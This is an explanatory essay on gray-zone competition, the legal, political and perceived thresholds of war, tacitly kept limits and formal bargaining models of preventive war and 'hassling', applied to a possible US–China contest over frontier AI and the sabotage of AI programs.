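# Gray-zone competition and the thresholds between coercion and war

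## What the gray zone is and what its thresholds separate

The gray zone is hostile or coercive conduct between states that goes beyond ordinary competition but stays short of open war. The historian Hal Brands, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), gives three leading examples: China's gradual expansion in the South China Sea, Russia's use of proxies and unacknowledged forces in Ukraine from 2014, and Iran's sponsorship of armed groups in the Middle East. A state that acts this way hopes to gain what it might otherwise have to fight for. The United States and China could use the same methods in their rivalry over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where each government can harm the other's industry without using military force.

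The term "gray zone" is fairly recent. Stoker and Whiteside (2020), in *Blurred Lines*, found it in a 1995 article on international law and in Japan's 2010 defense guidelines. It became popular in 2015, after General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command, told Congress about conflicts that fit neither war nor peace.

### Two definitions

Votel's command, which runs the American military's commando and irregular forces, published its own definition in a September 2015 white paper. Maxwell (2015) reprints the key passage in *Defining the Gray Zone Challenge*. The command defined the gray zone as "competitive interactions" among states and other groups "that fall between the traditional war and peace duality". In these interactions, it is unclear what kind of conflict is under way, who the parties are, or which laws and policies apply. The command also called them "perspective-dependent".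 It considered the fighting in Ukraine in 2015 to be war for Ukraine, though not necessarily for others.

In *Mastering the Gray Zone* (2015), Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, defined gray zone conflict more narrowly than the command did, as a strategy that somebody chooses rather than a kind of situation. The strategy pursues political aims through an integrated campaign that uses mostly nonmilitary tools. Whoever uses it tries to stay under red lines (thresholds that a state announces, with a threat attached to crossing them) and moves toward the goal gradually instead of seeking a quick result.

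The definitions differ in what they include. The command's wording covers civil wars and terrorist groups, and Maxwell put revolution and insurgency at the center of the gray zone. Mazarr (2015), in *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order*, excludes terrorism, insurgency, and "hybrid" campaigns that mix regular and irregular military operations.

Mazarr's narrower set of actors is better suited to a question about two large states, but his insistence on campaigns is less helpful. If one state damaged the power supply of a rival's computing site in a single night, the act would be neither gradual nor part of an integrated campaign, yet few people would call it ordinary competition or war. In *The Characterization and Conditions of the Gray Zone*, Popp and Canna (2016) asked four specialists about a later official definition, and one of them, Christopher Paul of RAND, raised much the same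 doubt. He thought an aggressor might use a single instrument and might even use it openly.

US intelligence agencies had no agreed definition of the gray zone until Congress ordered one. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024) defines a gray zone campaign as one in which a state uses coercive or subversive means against another, breaks international norms or exploits gaps in them, and intends to remain below the "perceived threshold for direct armed conflict". Because the definition depends on what the state intends, a campaign can meet every part of it and still start a war, so the label is not evidence that an operation is safe.

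### Four instruments

States have many tools for this, among them proxies, propaganda and coast guards. Four matter most in a contest over technology:

- Sanctions restrict a target's trade or finance for the sake of some policy goal. Western governments have used them against Russia since 2014.
- Cyber operations use or attack computer systems, whether to spy, disrupt or destroy. Estonia suffered a wave of them from Russia in 2007.
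- Sabotage damages infrastructure or production, usually in secret. Diaz (2026), in *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, reports that China has cut cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands several times since 2023.
- Legal warfare, or lawfare, uses laws, courts and legal claims to gain what a state might otherwise seek by force. A government might, for instance, bring a spurious war-crimes accusation to the International Criminal Court to hamper an enemy's campaign.

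According to the National Intelligence Council, whether each of these belongs to the gray zone depends on who acts, what effect they intend and which norms apply.

### Some terms of strategy and of AI

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to change what another state does. It differs from taking the goal by force, which needs no decision from the victim. Deterrence is coercion meant to keep a rival from acting, while compellence is meant to make a rival act or stop what it is already doing. Elkus (2015), in *50 Shades of Gray*, takes the idea from the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling and describes it as hurting a foe and threatening more harm until the foe gives in.

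Threatening to wreck a rival's largest AI project if the rival goes ahead with it is deterrence. Wrecking part of the project and threatening more damage until the rival halts is compellence. Secretly breaking machines so that the project runs a year late is strictly neither, since the saboteur gets the delay whatever the rival decides. The distinction matters in practice because a threat works only if the rival hears of it, while secret sabotage often works best if the rival never finds out.

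Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant, so a step that looks minor to the attacker may still be escalation to the victim. An operation can escalate by becoming more frequent, more destructive or more visible, or by spreading to new places.

Attribution means establishing, and sometimes announcing, who carried out an operation. Intelligence officers distinguish covert operations, which hide the sponsor, from clandestine ones, which hide the operation. The victim of a covert operation may know that something has happened but still have to work out who did it. Diaz notes that the answer often comes late and only as a probability.

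A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects its rival to be stronger in the coming years. A preemptive war is one that a state starts because it believes the rival will attack within hours or days. A preventive war can appeal even to a government that faces no immediate danger.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, though there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence would be AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

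Developers produce a frontier model in a training run, in which many thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings full of computers that need a lot of power and cooling. A big data center is hard to hide, and a training run lasts long enough for someone to interfere with it. The finished model, however, is a file, so damage to one building does not destroy it if copies exist elsewhere.

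### Three thresholds

A threshold is a limit that, once crossed, makes the other side treat the conflict as different in kind and more serious. The single phrase "the threshold of war" covers at least three thresholds, and a state can cross one without crossing the others.

One threshold is legal. The UN Charter forbids the use of force and permits self-defense against an armed attack, which is more serious. Whether an operation reached either level depends on what it did, such as whether it caused deaths or physical damage. The Geneva Conventions, which govern conduct in armed conflict, also apply according to the facts, as Diaz notes, regardless of the labels politicians choose.

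Another threshold is the political one, the point at which a government chooses to fight. No legal finding sets off that choice. According to Diaz, NATO holds that a hybrid attack can trigger Article 5, the alliance's promise of collective defense, but only through a political decision each time, first by the country under attack and then by its allies.

Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, showed in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that this threshold depends only loosely on the facts of an attack. Washington treated the 1965 North Vietnamese attack on an American helicopter base at Pleiku as a basis for open war, but decades later it treated comparable attacks by Iranian proxies on American facilities in Iraq as part of a low-level contest. In 1965 the United States had already decided to go to war and needed an occasion. The national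 security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later compared Pleikus to streetcars, meaning that another would come along sooner or later.

The use of force does not reliably lead to war. Russian aircraft struck Turkish soldiers in Syria, and no war followed. War can also follow from measures that involve no force. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kaushal recalls that Japan's leaders in 1941 took American sanctions as a cause for war. Their reasoning was preventive, since they thought relations were past repair and that waiting would only mean fighting on worse terms.

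The last threshold, the one the rival believes in, is the one that guides its actions. In his interview with Popp and Canna, Paul described an aggressor that judges where America's limit lies and deliberately stays below it. He put that limit well below large-scale fighting. In his view, the aggressor wants to avoid any response, military or not, that would hurt it as much as the aggression helped it.

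Such beliefs can be wrong or go out of date. Elkus wrote that Pakistan backed militants against India and launched its 1999 Kargil operation on the assumption that India would not retaliate, while India was growing steadily more likely to do so. Rivals also try to shape each other's beliefs. India, which is stronger in conventional arms, would like support for terrorism to count as an act of war. Pakistan threatens to answer an Indian invasion with weapons of mass destruction so that India will keep treating that support as less than an act of war. Rivals settle some limits of this sort tacitly.

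A state that carefully stays within the law may therefore still end up at war if it misjudges the other government's politics. Leaders also may not know what they would fight over until it happens, in which case their rival has no definite threshold to identify.

### Is the concept any use?

The main complaint about the gray zone is that it covers nearly everything states do short of war, none of it new. Elkus objected that one label covered Russia's deniable soldiers, Chinese maritime claims and Boko Haram's terrorism in Nigeria, and that the older ideas of limited war and compellence already described whatever was coherent in it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward*, analysts have since applied the term to both the invasion and occupation of an entire state and letting Canada buy maritime monitoring devices.

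Stoker and Whiteside want to drop the term "gray zone". They fear that a government that cannot tell whether it is at war will make bad strategy. They point out that the United States got through the Cold War without becoming confused about whether it was at war with the Soviet Union, when such confusion could have ended in nuclear catastrophe.

Defenders of the gray-zone concept conceded early that the phenomenon was not new. Votel, Cleveland and colleagues (2016), in *Unconventional Warfare in the Gray Zone*, called it "hardly new" and counted the entire Cold War as a 45-year example, which lends some support to the critics' argument that the concept is too broad. Mazarr agreed that the tools were old but thought that states now combined them with more coherence, purpose and urgency. He attributed this to nuclear weapons and trade, which have made major war so unattractive that ambitious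 states look for alternatives short of it.

Elkus (2015), in *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here*, answered that the same facts may instead make the behavior possible, since the protection of its nuclear weapons could make Russia feel free to act in Ukraine. He added that the United States, Britain and France have also used such methods while defending the existing order. Both points seem right, but neither shows that the category is empty.

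Nadia Schadlow made the practical case for the term in *It's a Gray, Gray World* (2020). China's artificial islands changed the situation in the South China Sea without violence, and she doubted that either "war" or "peace" describes that. She also argued that much of the contest with China is over trade, investment and supply chains, which are outside the Pentagon's purview, and that civilian officials will never think of their work as war but may accept that they are competing.

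Milevski (2024), in *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?*, replied that something can be both peaceful and strategically important. He wondered whether Schadlow would deny that American pressure on the Dutch semiconductor company ASML not to do business with China was purely peaceful. The case is a good test because the most advanced AI chips depend on ASML's machines and the United States is the one applying the pressure. Anyone who puts the islands in the gray zone but leaves ASML out needs a reason other than who is acting.

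The more promising replies narrow the concept. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Brands accepts that the term has been stretched too far and insists that a usable definition must rule things out. The institute's later article on the term's persistent problems proposes sorting acts by their "likelihood of eruption", the chance that they lead to violent conflict, an idea borrowed from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Only acts with a moderate chance would count as gray-zone.

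Several hundred Indian troops entered Chinese-claimed ground at Doklam in 2017. The main forces were well apart, the border was unclear, and the two governments had experience settling such standoffs. If the same number of North Korean soldiers crossed the Demilitarized Zone, they would almost certainly be fired on. By this measure, Doklam belongs in the gray zone, routine trade policy falls below it, and the Korean crossing and Russia's annexation of Crimea fall above it.

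For AI, this is the most useful fix available, because the risk of war is what we want to know. But classifying an act this way requires first estimating how the victim will react, so the label cannot help with that estimate.

### The question for AI

One side can harm a rival's AI program without starting a war, as American limits on chip sales to China have shown. More severe harm is harder to judge. An intrusion that ruined a training run might kill nobody and leave the building standing, so it would seem to fall well short of the legal threshold. It could still come much closer to the political threshold, the point at which the rival decides to fight. A government that thought superintelligence was close, and that coming second meant permanent weakness, might see a year's delay much as Japan's leaders saw the sanctions of 1941. Washington and Beijing have little precedent for judging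 how much damage, and of what kind, would lead the other to fight.

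## How rivals find and keep limits without an agreement

Enemies have often kept limits that they never negotiated, sometimes through long and bloody wars. Most later writers start from Schelling's explanation in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that states at war bargain over both the outcome and the way they fight. They can seldom draft terms for the fighting, so they propose limits through what they do and what they refrain from doing. For example, an air force that turns back at the same river every day is offering to treat the river as a limit. Actions can convey little detail, so the limits have to be simple.

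### Why simple limits last

The European powers did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War. "No gas" was a rule that each side could recognize without guessing at its terms. Schelling allowed that a rule permitting some gas, such as only against soldiers or only by the defender, might have been fairer. But each side would have had to guess which version the other had in mind, and one wrong guess might have ended all restraint. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed chemical weapons, but in his view it merely supplied a rule that both sides could keep if they chose. They had a reason to keep it because they feared retaliation in kind.

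The limits in the Korean War were partly geographical. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China and did not use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not bomb the vital port of Pusan or attack American bases in Japan. Within those limits, the fighting was about as dense as in the campaigns of the world wars. The Yalu worked well as a limit because it was both a river and a national border, which made it more noticeable than any line ten miles beyond it.

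Such limits rest on what each side expects of the other. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large conventional raid, but if everyone expects its first use to make a war far more dangerous, they will hesitate to use it. Precedent strengthens this expectation. Schelling thought that if Washington had wanted to use nuclear weapons freely in later wars, it had a strong reason to use some in Korea, even without a military need, to make them ordinary.

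A limit can also fail when nobody has cheated. In Schelling's reading, China entered the Korean War mainly to stop the American army from conquering the whole peninsula, not in response to an American breach of the rules.

Vietnam was a hard test for Schelling's ideas. After the Tonkin Gulf incident in 1964, President Johnson ordered air strikes that he called "limited and fitting", and all but one of 33 senators on two committees approved. Schelling conceded that the enemy's view was the one that mattered. From 1965 the United States bombed North Vietnam in graduated steps to show what further defiance would bring, but Hanoi fought on. That is strong evidence against the idea that a government can send a precise message with bombs, but weaker evidence against Schelling's account of limits, because an enemy can recognize a border without agreeing on what the bombing means. American armies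 never invaded the North, and nobody used a nuclear weapon.

### Kahn's ladder and Snyder's paradox

Herman Kahn tried to map the whole range of conflict in *On Escalation* (1965). His escalation ladder has 44 rungs, from a crisis that is mostly talk to all-out, uncontrolled nuclear war, and six gaps divide the rungs into groups. Strategists call such a gap a firebreak when both sides recognize it and it slows escalation, as a cleared strip slows a forest fire. The best-known firebreak separates conventional from nuclear weapons, and researchers have since run experiments to test how reluctant people are to cross it.

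Kahn put a "peaceful" worldwide embargo on rung 20 of his escalation ladder, just below the nuclear firebreak and eight rungs above a large conventional war. Few people would put it there now. The order of the rungs is a judgment, and two governments may rank the same steps differently. Beijing may place a ban on chip sales much higher than Washington does.

In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what came to be called the stability–instability paradox. If two states can each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, neither will start a nuclear war. But for the same reason, neither can easily convince the other that it would answer a border raid or an act of sabotage with nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks become safer to try, so stability at the nuclear level permits more conflict below it. Snyder saw that the opposite could also happen, because fear that a small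 fight might grow into a nuclear one discourages small fights.

The war in Ukraine may be an example. *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) recounts that Russia invaded and put its nuclear forces on alert, while Western states armed Ukraine but slowed some deliveries for fear of nuclear use. Each side hurt the other badly, but neither crossed the nuclear threshold. The essay also describes how AI could undermine the paradox, which depends on each side trusting its nuclear forces to survive a first strike. A state might lose that trust if AI-assisted surveillance could find its mobile missiles and submarines. Sabotaging a rival's AI program would then be part of a contest over nuclear survival, and the rival might not tolerate it as it would other low-level conflict.

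### Salami tactics and the fait accompli

A state can try to take something behind a rival's red line without provoking the threatened response. One method is the fait accompli, which Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates with an armed thief who meets a rich man holding a wallet. The thief can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli.

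Between states, the challenger picks a gain small enough that the victim might not fight for it, then takes it without asking, often by surprise. The victim must then either accept the loss or start the shooting itself. The challenger doesn't need a believable threat to make the gain, though it may need one to keep it. Russia took Crimea this way in 2014. According to the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, and suffered one casualty.

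Salami tactics are a series of limited faits accomplis, each too thin a slice to fight over. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same book, credited their invention to children. A child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and at no point does the parent find a step worth punishing. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, modeled the decision to start and found five conditions that favor it:

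- retaliation would be costly for the victim;
- the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain;
- the seizure itself is easy;
- the challenger can calm fears that it will come back for more;
- there is in fact more to take.

The last two conditions pull against each other, since every new slice makes the reassurance harder to believe.

Faits accomplis are common. Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, Argentina's landing in the Falklands, led to war. No third country fired a shot for the victim in any of the others. Still, seizing even a small gain is risky. Altman's later book, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarizes, draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and finds that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. He judged in 2018 that this kind of miscalculation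 was the most likely way for a war with Russia or China to start.

Defenders also escalate in small steps. Charap and Shapiro (2024), in *U.S. Escalation in Ukraine Needs a Plan*, warned that steadily growing Western aid might eventually cross a real Russian red line. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (*International Affairs*, 2025) argues instead that Washington was too cautious from early 2023 and that Ukraine suffered as a result. The disagreement is hard to settle because there is no way to tell where a red line was if nobody crossed it.

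In an AI rivalry, either side could use a fait accompli. A state could train a forbidden model in secret and announce it once copies exist in several places, leaving its rival to accept the model or attack. A state could also wreck a rival's computing site overnight and leave the owner to decide whether to start a war over it.

### Four weaknesses, and the Berlin blockade

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, identified four weaknesses in red lines and argued that challengers win more by finding such weaknesses than by showing greater willingness to fight.

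An arbitrary line has no natural feature to mark it, so the first step beyond it looks much like the last step before it. An imprecise line leaves room to argue about what it forbids. For example, Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, but its ambassador told American officials in 1968 that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced. If a line is unverifiable, the state that drew it cannot tell whether anyone has crossed it. An incomplete line blocks one route to a goal but leaves another open, as when a government forbids a country to extract plutonium but overlooks uranium enrichment.

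Altman found that two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, either an unclear border or an island positioned ambiguously between two countries. This fits the theory, but states are also more likely to want land whose ownership they already dispute, so ambiguity may not fully explain the pattern.

In the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, one of his two main cases, both sides looked for gaps. American, British and French troops held the western sectors of Berlin, about 100 miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany. They were far too few to defend the city, but they served as a tripwire because a Soviet attack would have killed some of them and probably started a war.

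The tripwire guarded against an assault but not against a blockade. In June 1948, after the Western powers introduced a new currency, Soviet forces stopped road, rail and canal traffic to the western sectors of Berlin without firing on anyone. To reopen the roads, the West would have had to send an armed convoy through and risk firing first. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, favored trying, but President Truman's government refused.

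The Soviet barrier left the air routes to Berlin open. A written agreement of 1945 gave the Western powers three air corridors to the city, while their claim to the roads rested on looser understandings. The Western powers began to fly in supplies, mostly coal and food (Harrington, *Berlin on the Brink*). Stalin now faced the choice he had tried to force on Truman, because his forces could stop the airlift only by shooting down unarmed transport planes. They harassed the planes but did not shoot, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

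Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, drew a different lesson from the blockade and the later Berlin crises, that Soviet leaders were reluctant to push too hard. Both readings are partly right. Stalin's caution explains why nobody attacked the planes, but not how the West kept the city without fighting. For that, the West needed a route that the Soviets could close only by shooting first. The United States also signaled resolve by moving heavy bombers to Britain that summer.

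Altman concludes that tripwires are often the best defense against a fait accompli, but warns that placing one can itself be a provocation. A computing site has no obvious tripwire. An attack would endanger any foreign engineers stationed there, but no government is likely to admit them to its most secret project.

### Secrecy and provocation

Visibility can help limits hold. The political scientist Austin Carson argued in *Secret Wars* (2018) that secrecy can help too, and that rivals sometimes work together to hide things.

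From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea. They flew from bases in China in jets with Chinese or North Korean markings, and their commanders kept them away from the front and the sea so that no pilot would be captured. American intelligence worked out who they were, but Washington said nothing because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. Moscow could see that Washington was keeping quiet, and each government learned from the other's silence that both wanted the war to stay limited. Carson calls this collusion, though the two governments never discussed it.

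The episode complicates Schelling's account. He reported that some people regarded organized combat between Soviet and American troops as an "ultimate threshold", beyond which general war must follow. But the two air forces had already fought each other in Korea for more than two years. The threshold that mattered was public knowledge of the fighting, which both governments took care to prevent.

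Cho (2018), in *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, argues that a bold step in a crisis can raise the rival's resolve as well as show the resolve of the state that takes it. The step arouses anger and a concern for honor, so the rival government may find it harder to give way than before. Standard theories of crisis expect the rival to become more likely to back down. Cho tested the mechanism on members of the public in a survey experiment, built three formal models around it, and looked for it in Chinese sources on the 1962 war with India and the 1969 border clashes with the Soviet Union. American officials worried about the same thing in the Cuban missile crisis. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara preferred a naval blockade to an air strike partly because a sudden attack might provoke a Soviet response that led to general war.

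Carson's and Cho's arguments are compatible if visibility determines which one applies. A government can leave an injury unanswered if its public never hears about it, but even a public injury does not always force it to escalate. South Korea did not go to war in 2010 when North Korea sank its warship *Cheonan* and later shelled Yeonpyeong Island. Kaushal, writing for the Modern War Institute, attributes this restraint to fear of what would follow, since North Korea had weapons of mass destruction and artillery within reach of Seoul.

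Rival governments would find it harder to collude in concealing AI sabotage than they did in the Korean War, because a private company may own the damaged site and its customers would notice an outage within minutes. If the sabotage looked like a hardware fault, both governments could still publicly treat it as one.

### Three candidate thresholds for AI

A limit that hostile governments can keep without talking should mark a difference in kind rather than degree, and both sides should be able to see when someone crosses it. It should also block other ways to make the same gain. The state guarding the limit must plausibly care enough to act. Schelling remarked that nobody doubted the British would fight on their beaches, but going to war for Poland was a matter of policy. Finally, the losing side must be able to tolerate the limit.

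Physical destruction is the best of the three candidates. A rule of "no damage to buildings or machines" is either kept or broken, with few cases in between. A burned data center is easy to see, and bombing has long been treated as an act of war. Some cases are unclear, because malicious code can also break equipment, as Stuxnet did to Iranian centrifuges. The larger problem is that the rule would exclude missiles and explosives but allow many other hostile acts, such as ruining a training run or stealing a model. The side that suffered most from these acts might decide that the rule no longer served its interests.

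A limit based on deaths looks simpler still, and deaths arouse the anger that Cho describes. The Philippines has drawn such a red line in the South China Sea. But the precedents are weak, because states have let many killings pass without war, including those of the 46 sailors of the *Cheonan*. "Some deaths" also raises the same questions as "some gas". It is unclear whether the death of one night watchman would count, or that of a hospital patient in a power cut that the attacker never intended. Few people work in a data center, so an attacker could destroy one without killing anyone, though carelessness could lead it to cross the line by accident. Avoiding deaths is a sensible rule for any government that wants to prevent a war, but it would protect very little of an AI program.

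A limit on AI capability restrains the builder, while the other two limits restrain the saboteur. Proposals to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, such as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), need some limit of this kind, but it has all four of Altman's weaknesses. A line set at a certain number of computing operations in a training run is arbitrary, because nothing distinguishes that number from one slightly higher. A line at "superintelligence" is imprecise, because no agreed test for it exists. Either line is hard to verify, because outsiders can see a data center from a satellite but cannot see what a model inside it can do. A limit on computing also leaves a gap, because better algorithms can reach the forbidden ability with less computing than the rule allows.

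The forum essay *Smokey, this is not Nam, or already over the red line* argues that AI safety limits face a related problem because abilities grow unevenly and through many small improvements, so no single step stands out. This resembles salami tactics, except that the developer need not intend it. Basing limits on something countable has its own risk. Lebovic (2016) argued in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that Western governments fixated on tangible indicators in Iran's nuclear program and gave too little thought to Iran's goals, and a count of chips could mislead in the same way.

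Limits on behavior might work better. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) proposes boundaries on what AI systems do and on what people use them for. A rule such as "no AI attacks on nuclear command systems" bans a kind of act, as "no gas" did. But a rival could secretly build the means for such an attack, then break the rule when it mattered. A government that feared this would want to act against the rival's data center before then, and would have to decide whether to cross the line against physical destruction.

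## Formal models of when limited harm prevents war and when it causes it

A government that keeps to a limit today must consider what its rival will be able to do in a few years. Political scientists study this problem with formal models, which are simplified bargaining games written in mathematics. The modeler decides what each state wants and can do, then works out how each would act if it pursued its own interest and expected the other to do the same. Researchers can use such a model to find out which facts would have to change to prevent a war and whether limited harm can change them, but they can't use it to predict a war.

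### The commitment problem

Most of these models build on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon argued that because war is destructive, two states that know roughly how it would end should both do better by agreeing on that outcome without fighting. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they could not reach such a bargain.

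One of his answers is the commitment problem. Suppose one state is growing stronger. It could offer its rival permanently generous terms that both would prefer to war. But once it is stronger, it will have an incentive to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to the old terms. The rival foresees this and may decide to fight while its chances of winning are still good.

In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance from the next period on, and c is the declining state's cost of fighting. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, the declining state attacks when the shift in power is large compared with c.

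In this model, both states know the balance of power and understand each other's motives, and neither is especially greedy. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, though it does not expect an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. The United States did not want to bargain with a state that controlled so much oil, even though it did not think Iraq would go on from Kuwait to invade American territory. Similarly, China could fear an American superintelligence without expecting an American attack, if it expected to be unable to refuse any American demand once the superintelligence existed.

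Fearon also noted that a rising state may benefit from giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that had gained territory let its rivals take some too. An AI developer could easily hand over a copy of a model, but it would struggle to prove that it had not kept a better one.

### A worked example

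This simplified example uses illustrative numbers, not estimates for any real pair of states. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war now gives the winner the prize in both periods. The declining state would win with probability 0.8 now but only 0.4 later, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. As in Fearon's model, the rising state makes the offers and never concedes more than it has to.

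War now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, war would be worth only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to it, so the rising state offers 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to the declining state, so it fights. The rising state gets 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would have preferred to divide the total of 2 peacefully, with 1.6 for the declining state and 0.4 for the rising state, but the rising state had no way to guarantee the declining state's share in the second period.

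Now suppose the declining state can use hassling, Peter Schram's term for low-level operations that slow a rival's rise without full war, and that hassling lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. The value of peace then depends on how much the hassling slows the rival's rise.

| Declining state's choice | Its later chance of winning | Most that peace is worth to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hassling | 0.40 | 1.30 | War |
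| Weak hassling | 0.50 | 1.35 | War |
| Break-even hassling | 0.65 | 1.50 | Indifferent |
| Effective hassling | 0.70 | 1.55 | Peace |

Effective hassling also helps its victim. The rising state can concede enough to avoid war and still keep 0.4 after the damage, compared with 0.3 from war. It therefore has reason to tolerate the sabotage as well as to complain about it.

Without hassling, raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3 in this example does not prevent it, because a costlier war also weakens the declining state's bargaining position later. The cost must exceed 0.6 for the states to remain at peace. A full war between nuclear powers would surely cost far more than the equivalent of that, which is the best reason to doubt that the United States or China would start one over AI. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that either would take more limited action.

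### Hassling in place of war

Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, found that low-level operations against a rival can prevent a war. When a rival's rise rules out any peaceful bargain, weakening the rival can make a bargain possible again, and both states can end up better off than if they had fought. Scholars and officials had mostly regarded such operations as dangerous because a misstep could start a war.

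He examined three cases. In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, disabled Syrian air defenses with a cyberattack and bombed the site, and no war followed. The other two cases were American operations against Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Hassling may have postponed war in these cases, but it did not prevent it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and Russia began a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the year after the article appeared.

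The difference may lie in the target. Syria's reactor was one building that had taken years to construct, and a single raid destroyed it. Russia was trying to stop Ukraine from moving toward the West, which took repeated effort. A state in that position must keep its later chances above the break-even point each time. An AI program looks more like the second kind of target because its strength is spread over many data centers, a skilled workforce and files that can be copied. Iran's nuclear program, which its enemies sabotaged for years before attacking it openly, is another test case.

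### Sanctions and trade barriers

Sanctions can prevent war without violence. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, modeled a state that uses them to slow an adverse shift in power that it would otherwise fight to stop. Sanctions with this purpose should be judged against what would have happened without them, rather than by whether the target gives in, which is how most people judge them. By that standard, a sanctioning state may have done well even if it ends up worse off than when it started. The standard is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because nobody can observe whether a war would have happened without the sanctions.

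According to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the model, weak sanctions leave the shift in power intact, while very harsh ones may push the target to arm quickly or attack before the sanctions take effect. In the model, moderate sanctions lower the risk of war. The main example is Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran's forces depended on Western parts, and by the end of the war only 12 of its 500 helicopters could fly. Japan's response to American sanctions in 1941 is consistent with the model's claim about very harsh ones.

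In AI competition, the effect of limiting chip sales depends largely on which state is declining. If the United States fears that China will catch up, the limits slow China's rise and reduce any American motive to fight. But if China expects an American breakthrough to leave it behind, China is the declining state, and the same limits make its decline steeper and could alarm it. In the worked example, this would be like cutting the declining state's later chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.2, which lowers the value of peace from 1.3 to 1.1.

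Harm can also keep the peace without slowing anyone's rise. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War* (2021), Liu and Wen modeled a rising state that maintains trade barriers. The barriers shrink the market the two states would fight over, so a victor would win less. They prevent war only if war would leave them in place while peace would let the rising state remove them later. In the worked example, barriers that cut the prize from 1 to 0.6 would make war worth 0.86 to the declining state and peace worth up to 0.9.

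Liu and Wen interpret US–China trade this way. China removed many barriers to join the World Trade Organization in 2001, commerce boomed, and in 2018 the United States started a trade war. However, that "war" was over tariffs, and one case cannot rule out other explanations. An earlier version of the paper, *Hassling as Money Burning*, applied the same reasoning to minor military clashes that would continue even after a larger war and so reduce the value of winning it.

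### When better sabotage makes things worse

A companion paper, Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* (2020), describes how being good at hassling can backfire. In its model, a rising state first chooses how much to invest in something that will make it stronger, such as a weapons program. Its rival sees the investment and then accepts it, hassles or goes to war. The rival's ability to hassle has a public part, such as aircraft it has already used, and a private part, such as a secret cyberweapon or its own willingness to act. The rising state therefore cannot be sure how much it can invest before it provokes a war.

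Schram compared a rival with weak public capabilities to one with better ones, and found that improving those capabilities can hurt the rival in either of two ways.

Better tools for sabotage can make a state's response predictable to a rising rival. A state with poor tools might have to go to war to stop a weapons program, and even if it would not, it can bluff. With better tools, the bluff stops working because the rising state expects sabotage. In one of Schram's numerical examples, the rising state raises its investment from 0.625 to 0.7 on the model's scale. War happens in neither case, but a state that is privately good at sabotage loses part of the benefit it got from keeping that secret.

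Better hassling can also embolden the rising state. In another example, it greatly increases what the more capable kind of rival would tolerate without going to war, but hardly changes what the less capable kind would. The rising state doesn't know which kind it faces. Before the improvement, it invests 0.625 and runs no risk of war. Afterward, it invests 0.825 and accepts a one-in-five chance of war because the likely gain is now much larger.

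Schram applied this to Saddam Hussein. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days because Iraq had obstructed inspectors. Saddam survived, kept inspectors away and later told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike and that he had worried more about exposing his weakness to Iran. Before the 2003 war, one of his advisers said he expected air strikes rather than troops because of America's experience in Somalia. Saddam's own account is weaker evidence because he gave it in captivity. Schram concedes that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been less capable of precision bombing.

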